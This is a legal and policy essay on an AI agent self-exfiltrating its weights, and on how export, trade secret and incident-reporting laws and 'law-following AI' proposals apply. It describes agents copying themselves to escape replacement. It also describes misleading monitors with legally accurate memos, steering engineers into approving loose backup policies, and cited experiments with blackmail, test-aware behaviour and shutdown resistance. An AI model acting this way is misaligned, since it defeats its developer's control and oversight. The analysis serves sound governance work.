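General Prohibition Ten repeats the Part 764 ban on storing, using or selling an item while knowing of an export violation. As BIS publishes it, the ban also covers disposing of the item, and no licence exception applies. It binds foreigners too. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, a rule on goods sent illegally to Libya, restates the ban as covering any person, "including a non-U.S. Third Party".

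Read literally, this leaves a host with no lawful option once it knows the weights arrived illegally. It may not store the files, and deleting them might count as disposing of them. Under Section 764.5, however, anyone can notify BIS of the violation and ask for permission to do something otherwise forbidden. Returning the item to the United States requires only a notification.

That shortcut suits physical goods better than files, because sending the weights back to the developer leaves the original on the host's disk, and somebody still has to delete it. "Dispose of" appears in a list with selling and lending, so a court might read it as passing the item on rather than destroying it. BIS would be very unlikely to punish someone for wiping a disk they had already reported. Still, the developer should ask for permission to delete in the same email that discloses the transfer. Permission covers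 only future dealings and doesn't excuse the original violation.

The prohibition also complicates the developer's use of the weights it still has. If the "item" is the technology itself, the developer knowingly uses something connected with a violation every time it runs its own model. BIS is unlikely to intend that. The sensible reading is that the item is the copy that left, but the rule is written as if an exported item is no longer where it started.

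A foreign host can't avoid this by leaving the developer's letter unread. BIS guidance on what counts as knowledge tells companies to watch for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest a problem.

### Reports under California and New York law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One kind of incident is unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a model's weights. Exfiltration counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition doesn't name self-exfiltration, but it doesn't require a human thief either, so it can cover copying by an agent.

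A copy sitting unused in Frankfurt therefore triggers no report under that heading. Two others might apply in variants of the case:

- A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agent in the running case left its transfer in the logs. If it had disguised the transfer as a backup, the developer might have to report it with nobody hurt.
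- A developer must report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion in lost property when a model evades its developer's control. Property includes intangible property. If an agent posted weights worth $2 billion publicly and destroyed their secrecy, the developer's own loss might count. The legislature was probably thinking of other victims, but the definition isn't limited to them.

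The act also indirectly regulates prevention. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". If the developer in the running case had promised in its framework that a person would approve every transfer of weights, it could face a penalty for breaking that promise even though it had no incident to report. The weakness of this requirement is that the developer writes the framework itself.

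New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) uses the same definition of an incident and applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Section 1422 (New York State Senate, *Reporting*) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, a much shorter period than California's, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

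The first version of the New York law would have covered more escapes. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes its trigger as evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including harm enabled by the compromise or release of weights. A quiet copy of a dangerous model could have met that test. The amendment replaced the test with California's narrower definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

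Reporting shouldn't endanger the trade secret, since both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. But because the definitions are narrow, regulators will usually hear about an escape only after it has hurt someone, when it may be too late to contain the copy.

### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the only one of the three texts that names self-exfiltration. Signing it is voluntary and can help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but can do so in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

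Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a signatory commits to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the chain of events, the harm and the signatory's response. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

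The Code's glossary, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats whatever follows "including" as the minimum a term covers. On that reading, self-exfiltration always counts as a serious incident, even if nobody is hurt. A developer might still argue that a harmless copy isn't "serious", and Latham & Watkins notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unsettled.

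The glossary defines self-exfiltration as the model's access to, or transfer of, its weights from secure storage. The agent in the running case clearly did this, and its valid credentials don't change that. The definition is too broad, because taken literally it also covers an agent that only opened its own weights during an authorised maintenance job.

The Code requires prevention as well as disclosure. Signatories must treat a model that might exfiltrate itself as an insider threat, and ASIS International lists sandboxes, or isolated environments, among the required precautions. Signatories must also keep a register of every place where unreleased weights are stored and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, which might have notified someone on the night of the transfer. A model weaker than one already available for download is exempt from these security duties.

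The Code sets no fines, but the Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act itself, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which reduces the legal risk of reporting.

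| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names self-exfiltration? | No, only exfiltration | No, only exfiltration | Yes |
| Does a harmless copy trigger a report? | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 5 days |
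| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | None in the Code; fines under the AI Act |
| Duty to prevent? | Large developers must follow their own published framework | Large developers must follow their own published framework | Yes, with specified security measures |

### A timetable for the Frankfurt copy

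Suppose the agent sends the weights to Frankfurt on the night of Tuesday 1 December 2026, and security staff find the transfer the next morning. The host is an ordinary German company. The developer has signed the EU Code and sells access to the model in Europe, and the model is large enough for the state laws to apply.

| Date | Step | Must the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Stop the agent, save the logs, check the host against the blacklists, then delete the copy or write to the host | No fixed legal deadline, but delay puts the trade secret at risk |
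| 3 December | Urgent report under California law | Only for a critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 7 December | First report to the EU's AI Office | Yes |
| 17 December | Ordinary report to California | Only if the facts amount to a critical safety incident |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's law takes effect | A report is due within 72 hours if the developer then learns that the copy has injured someone |
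| 4 January | First update to the AI Office | Yes, if the incident is unresolved |
| 60 days after resolution | Final report to the AI Office | Yes |

If the host were on the Entity List, the developer should also notify BIS on 2 December, and the full account would be due by 31 May 2027. If Anthropic's Fable weights had been copied to an ordinary German host in June, the developer should have given BIS the same notice, because the transfer needed a licence at that time.

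The AI Office's deadlines would be the same if the server were in Virginia, because they depend on the developer's commitments under the Code and not on where the copy went. They would also still apply if the host deleted the files on 3 December. The incident counts as resolved only after the developer has dealt with the harm as far as possible and addressed the risk that the model will copy itself again. If the agent still has the same credentials in January, the developer will have to keep sending updates.

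## Whether an AI designed to obey the law would have to refuse

Probably nobody is liable when an agent copies its developer's weights to an ordinary host and the files sit there unused, so an agent trained to obey the law might conclude that it may make the copy. Whether it would be right depends on what obeying the law means for an agent that most laws don't address.

### Duties without personhood

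O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should obey the law while serving the people they work for, and should refuse illegal orders. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that helps their principal and they expect to get away with it. A law-following agent would read statutes and cases as written, so nobody would have to translate each rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws it should follow, but they give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law. They think the case is strongest for agents that do the work of government officials.

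Under their proposal, the law would treat an agent as a "legal actor", attributing actions to it and imposing duties on it without having to give it rights. The law already does roughly the reverse for young children and people in comas, who have rights but few or no duties. In reply to the objection that an AI is only a tool, O'Keefe and colleagues accept that we rightly blame the stabber and not the knife. They argue, however, that if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

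No AI system is a legal actor today. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks making AI systems legal actors would be the easiest part of the proposal to implement. Spain already has "entities without legal personhood", such as investment funds and communities of property owners, which hold their own assets and can be sued or fined in their own name.

Legal actorship would matter in the running case. At present a trade secret claim fails whether or not a court attributes the copying to the developer. If the law attributed the copying to the agent, the agent would have copied a secret belonging to someone else, the developer. Congress would still have to extend the DTSA to legal actors. If it did, suing an agent with no money would be pointless, but an agent built to obey the law would have a duty to comply with the statute.

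### Whether an agent can intend anything

Many legal duties depend on a state of mind, and a common objection is that an AI has none. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to bring something about, and that developers already try to train such dispositions into their models. Courts can't look inside human minds either, so they infer intent from evidence. For an AI agent, that evidence could include its instructions, training and written reasoning. One possible rule is that an agent "knows" any information someone gave it while it was working. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its decision, so innocent-looking reasoning shouldn't clear the agent.

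O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest leaving out the mental element. Their example is making a false written statement to obtain property, which is an offence for a human only if they know the statement is false or are reckless about it. An agent can follow that law by never making such statements. They would mark the AI version with an asterisk, as "deceptive business practice*". An agent would commit an offence of this kind if it did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

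This works less well for trade secret theft. Copying and uploading files is routine in a data centre, and a thief differs from a technician who makes an unapproved backup largely in intent. An agent following "trade secret theft*" would have to refuse the backup as well as the theft. That seems acceptable for frontier weights, since a person can approve the backup later.

### The literal test and the substitution test

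O'Keefe and colleagues come close to discussing self-exfiltration in a note suggesting that possessing an AI agent could mean possessing the model's weights. They also cite research on agents that evade oversight or resist being stopped. *How to Count AIs*, which cites their proposal, discusses weight exfiltration by name, but mainly as a question of incentives. Determining whether a law-following agent would refuse to copy itself requires applying their proposal to the facts.

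A literal test requires the agent to refuse only if some law forbids the agent itself from doing the act, while a substitution test requires it to refuse if the act would be illegal for a human. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes something very close to the substitution test as one way to align AI systems with law. The systems would follow the rules that would apply "as if such systems were human actors", whether or not those rules really apply. The paper draws some support from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which refer to model conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. Both statutes regulate developers, though, and don't order a model to do anything.

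The substitution test requires choosing which human to imagine in the agent's place. A stranger who received the developer's password owes the developer no contractual duty of secrecy, and much of the case against an employee depends on that duty. The fairest comparison is an engineer hired to do the same maintenance with the same credentials, because that is the role the developer gave the agent.

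In the Virginia version, the literal test allows the copying because trade secret law applies only to persons. The engineer would probably be liable for misappropriation, so under the substitution test the agent should refuse.

Whether an agent would have to refuse to copy its own weights depends on which laws it is designed to follow. An engineer who copied the weights only to save the model from deletion probably wouldn't be guilty of trade secret theft. An agent designed to follow only criminal law could therefore make the same copy for the same reason and pass the substitution test. It would refuse only if it also had to follow the civil law of trade secrets, which may or may not count as "basic" tort law.

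The result is the same for a transfer to Frankfurt in December 2026. It needs no licence, so export law gives neither the agent nor the engineer a reason to stop. The engineer's problem is still trade secret law. German law might matter too. Kolt and colleagues list several bases for choosing which law governs an agent, including where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer is and where the people it affects live. An agent that could make this choice itself could pick the most permissive law.

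The tests' consequences differ most when the agent posts the weights publicly. An engineer who did this would clearly be disclosing the employer's secret without consent. The literal test still allows it, and export law probably does too. So an agent that took the law literally could do the most damaging thing in the running case without breaking any rule addressed to it.

One could repair the literal test by telling the agent to refuse anything that would put its developer in breach of the law. This helps when the host is on an export blacklist, because the developer would probably face strict civil liability. It also helps if a large developer has promised in its published safety framework that a person will approve every transfer of weights. It usually makes no difference in the ordinary Virginia and Frankfurt cases. Reporting duties don't change this, because they cover what the developer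 must do after an escape and don't forbid the escape itself.

| Variant, December 2026 | Does a law forbid it to the agent? | Would it put the developer in breach? | Would it be illegal for an engineer with the same access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights to Virginia | No | Usually not | Probably, under trade secret law |
| Closed weights to Frankfurt | No | Usually not | Probably, under trade secret law |
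| Closed weights posted publicly | No | Usually not | Yes, under trade secret law |
| Closed weights to a blacklisted foreign host, unencrypted | Doubtful | Probably, under export law | Yes, under trade secret and export law |
| Open weights to Virginia or Frankfurt | No | No | No |
| Closed weights to Virginia or Frankfurt, with the owner's consent | No | No | No |

### When the substitution test allows the copy

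The last two rows show where the substitution test fails as a safeguard. An engineer who puts the open weights of a model like Qwen on a rented server does not take anyone's secret. The engineer may have misused the company's money, but an agent with a budget for servers might not even have done that. Under the test, the agent could not break into a machine to store the copy, but it would have no reason to refuse to store it on a machine it rented honestly.

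Consent has the same effect. Suppose the developer's written policy allows backups to "any commercial cloud provider", because whoever wrote it was thinking about ordinary data. The engineer could follow that policy without breaching a duty, and so could the agent, even if it made the backup because it expected to be replaced.

These failures have a common cause. Human employees can't make copies of themselves that work elsewhere, so nobody has needed a law against it. When we replace the AI agent with a human engineer, the weights become just another company file, and the substitution test measures the harm to the file's owner. The safety worry is that a copy may keep running where its developer can't stop it, and that worry remains even if the owner agreed to the transfer or the files were never secret.

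A full substitution could even help the agent. A person threatened with death may have a defence for breaking some laws, and an agent facing deletion might claim the same defence. The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues doesn't require giving agents any rights, so a designer could avoid this problem by having an agent adopt the engineer's duties without the engineer's claim to self-preservation.

### What an agent should do when the law is unclear

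Several answers in the table are qualified with "probably". O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an agent rely on its own legal judgment, but worry that it might reach wildly unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide. The prediction would have to leave out some ways of winning, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon.

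Self-exfiltration shows that the list needs another item. An agent that predicts whether a court would hold it liable will always conclude that it would not, because nobody can sue an AI agent. The same reasoning would also let it commit fraud. It must instead predict what a court would do to a human in its place, so predicting courts works only in combination with the substitution test.

Whether the AI would have to refuse also depends on how it interprets statutes. Kolt and colleagues list several methods a designer could choose, including textualism, which is based on a statute's words, and purposivism, which is based on its aims. A textualist agent would conclude that the DTSA doesn't cover its own conduct, because the statute refers to a "person". A purposivist agent would reason that Congress wanted to protect secrets from anyone with inside access, and that copying the weights defeats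 that purpose.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an AI agent should sometimes be able to do things that may turn out to be illegal, since perfect compliance is neither expected of people nor always desirable. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that transferring the weights is illegal. At the same odds, claiming a disputed tax deduction might be reasonable, because someone can correct the return. But a copy of the weights may be impossible to recall, and waiting for an engineer to answer a message takes only a few hours. The agent should therefore ask before making the transfer unless the chance that it is illegal is close to zero.

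### Exploiting the gap by being right

Under the literal test, a misaligned agent could justify copying itself in a legally accurate memo. It could write that it isn't a person, that the weights belong to the company running it and that sending them to Germany requires no licence, and a monitor that checked the memo for legal errors might find none.

Hernandez Delgado describes this danger in general terms. A capable agent trained to satisfy the letter of the law may look for the nearest strategy the wording doesn't prohibit. It might encrypt the files, avoid listed companies and choose an open model. But if developers want it to follow the spirit, it has to work out what the law is for, and she argues that this leads back to the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid.

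Her dilemma still applies here, but it is less severe than in most areas of law. People disagree about the purpose of privacy law, but hardly anyone thinks trade secret law is meant to let a company's software give away its most valuable file. The substitution test captures much of trade secret law's purpose without requiring the agent to have a theory of justice.

An agent could still get around the substitution test by changing the facts. If it wanted a copy outside the company, it could propose a looser backup policy, wait for a busy engineer to approve it and then rely on that consent. Under the engineer comparison, lying about its reasons would count as misrepresentation. It is less clear whether merely leaving out that it would benefit would also count.

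O'Keefe and colleagues also intend their agents to be loyal, and a loyal agent wouldn't send its developer's weights to a stranger, because the developer wouldn't want that. In the ordinary Virginia case, loyalty is a much better reason to refuse than anything in the U.S. Code. But self-exfiltration is itself a sign that loyalty has failed, and at that point a literal reading of the law gives no further protection. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" for good behaviour, but on a literal reading that bound is very low for self-copying.

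### Whether training an agent to obey the law would work

Hernandez Delgado doubts that training a model to obey the law is easier than training it towards any other goal. She relies partly on Anthropic's experiments with 16 leading models in simulated companies. Every major model tested engaged in some harmful behaviour, such as blackmail or leaking documents, when it faced replacement or a conflict with the company's goals. Directly instructing the models not to do these things reduced the behaviour but didn't end it, and some models acknowledged the rule in their reasoning before breaking it.

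That evidence is relevant to self-exfiltration because a threat of replacement is also a likely reason for a model to copy itself. It suggests that an agent might disregard the law in the situation where the developer needs it to comply. The experiments were artificial, so we can't infer from them how often this would happen in actual use.

She also worries about "performative compliance", in which a model obeys while it thinks it is being tested. In a study of 25 models that she cites, five were measurably more willing to produce harmful output when they appeared to believe they were in real use. In another study, eight models received 322 requests for acts that would violate the laws of war, and most of the models refused more than 90% of them. Those requests were openly illegal, but an agent that decides on its own to make a copy while tidying a storage system has no such request to refuse.

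O'Keefe and colleagues concede much of this, writing that present training methods often fail and that agents won't follow the law by default. Their main argument for using law is that elected legislatures make it and courts settle disputes about it, whereas a company chooses its model's values in private. This is a good argument that law is a legitimate standard for agents, but it doesn't show that they would follow it reliably. To address reliability, they would require agents to pass tests before taking on high-stakes work, especially in government. Hernandez Delgado would add repeated tests in varied settings, training that makes lawful conduct part of how the model describes itself, and monitoring after release. Monitoring suits self-exfiltration well, because a limit on outgoing traffic works whether or not the agent is inclined to obey the DTSA.

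### A direct rule against self-copying

A simpler approach is to give the agent a rule that doesn't depend on the law. The developer could train it never to copy or move its weights outside a list of approved machines unless a named person agrees, and enforce the same rule in the storage system. The agent then wouldn't need to know who owns the weights, whether Germany is a favoured export destination or what the law means by "person". The rule also covers open weights, and testers could check compliance from the logs without legal advice.

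Defenders of law-following AI can reply that a list of rules covers only what its writers foresaw. An agent forbidden to copy its weights might train a second model on its own answers, or persuade an employee to carry the files out. They can also note that models in Anthropic's experiments broke direct instructions, so a short rule isn't necessarily reliable. The usual argument about legitimacy is weaker here because few people would object to a company controlling where its own files go.

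The direct rule is better for this act, and the developer can adopt it while keeping the general duty. If the agent persuades an employee to steal the weights, the general duty covers that, because a human who did the same could be liable for inducing a breach of secrecy. The developer could treat the direct rule as fixed and tell the agent that no legal argument, however sound, permits breaking it.

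### A statute against self-exfiltration

Legislators could close the gap for every developer at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest two rules that legislators could build on. One would require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, and the other would ban knowingly possessing an agent that doesn't. If possession means having the weights, the ban could reach a host that knowingly stores such a model but never runs it, whereas storage alone is a weak basis for a claim under the DTSA.

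However, if no law forbids an agent to copy itself, an agent that has done so may still be law-following, and neither its developer nor its host has broken these general duties. To cover self-copying, the statute would have to name it.

One version would forbid an agent to transfer its weights to any place that the person responsible for it hasn't approved in writing. It would not require intent, and it could apply to the running agent whether its weights were open or closed. In practice, the law would rely mainly on provisions about people. A developer could be liable for giving an agent access to its weights without reasonable safeguards, as could anyone who knowingly ran an escaped copy. A ban on possession would need exceptions for researchers and for people who had lawfully downloaded open weights. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves warn that strict limits on who may possess AI agents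 could create new risks.

They also suggest chips that will not run an agent without a certificate of lawfulness. An escaped copy has the same weights as the approved original, so it could pass any check of the weights alone. The certificate would therefore have to be tied to a particular deployment and a responsible person.

### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs* relies on incentives rather than obedience. Its A-corp, a company run by AIs and owned by people, holds the money and computing power that its agents need. If the A-corp harms someone, a court can take some of those resources, so the agents have a reason to avoid harm even if none of them cares about the law.

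The paper claims that this would also discourage self-exfiltration. A copy made within the A-corp has no assets of its own, so the original must give up some of its budget to run it. A copy hidden outside the A-corp has no budget and would be "unbanked". Sellers of computing power would prefer registered A-corps because they can make enforceable contracts.

How well this deterrent works depends on the agent's goal. If the goal is to finish a task itself, a copy competes with it for resources, but if the goal is only that the task gets finished, money spent on a copy isn't wasted. The paper acknowledges that agents with the second goal would readily share control with their copies, so the deterrent is weakest for agents that have a good reason to multiply. It also cites tests by the research group Palisade in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the machine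 held their only copy, so some models may treat a spare copy as a form of survival.

A hidden copy that can't buy computing power might instead break into machines and run on them, as the copies in the replication experiment did. Some sellers would also prefer not to check who their customers are. The paper therefore doesn't rely on the market alone. It proposes requiring agents that act in public to register through an A-corp and requiring businesses to check their credentials, with penalties that might include joint liability for a business that didn't check. A hosting company in Frankfurt might ignore an American registry, but the paper predicts that control over access to US markets and computing power would lead many foreign firms to comply.

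The A-corp offers the least protection when the agent posts its weights publicly. The upload costs almost nothing, and the person who downloads the files may already own the chips to run them. A statute that made it illegal to knowingly run an escaped model would at least apply to that person.
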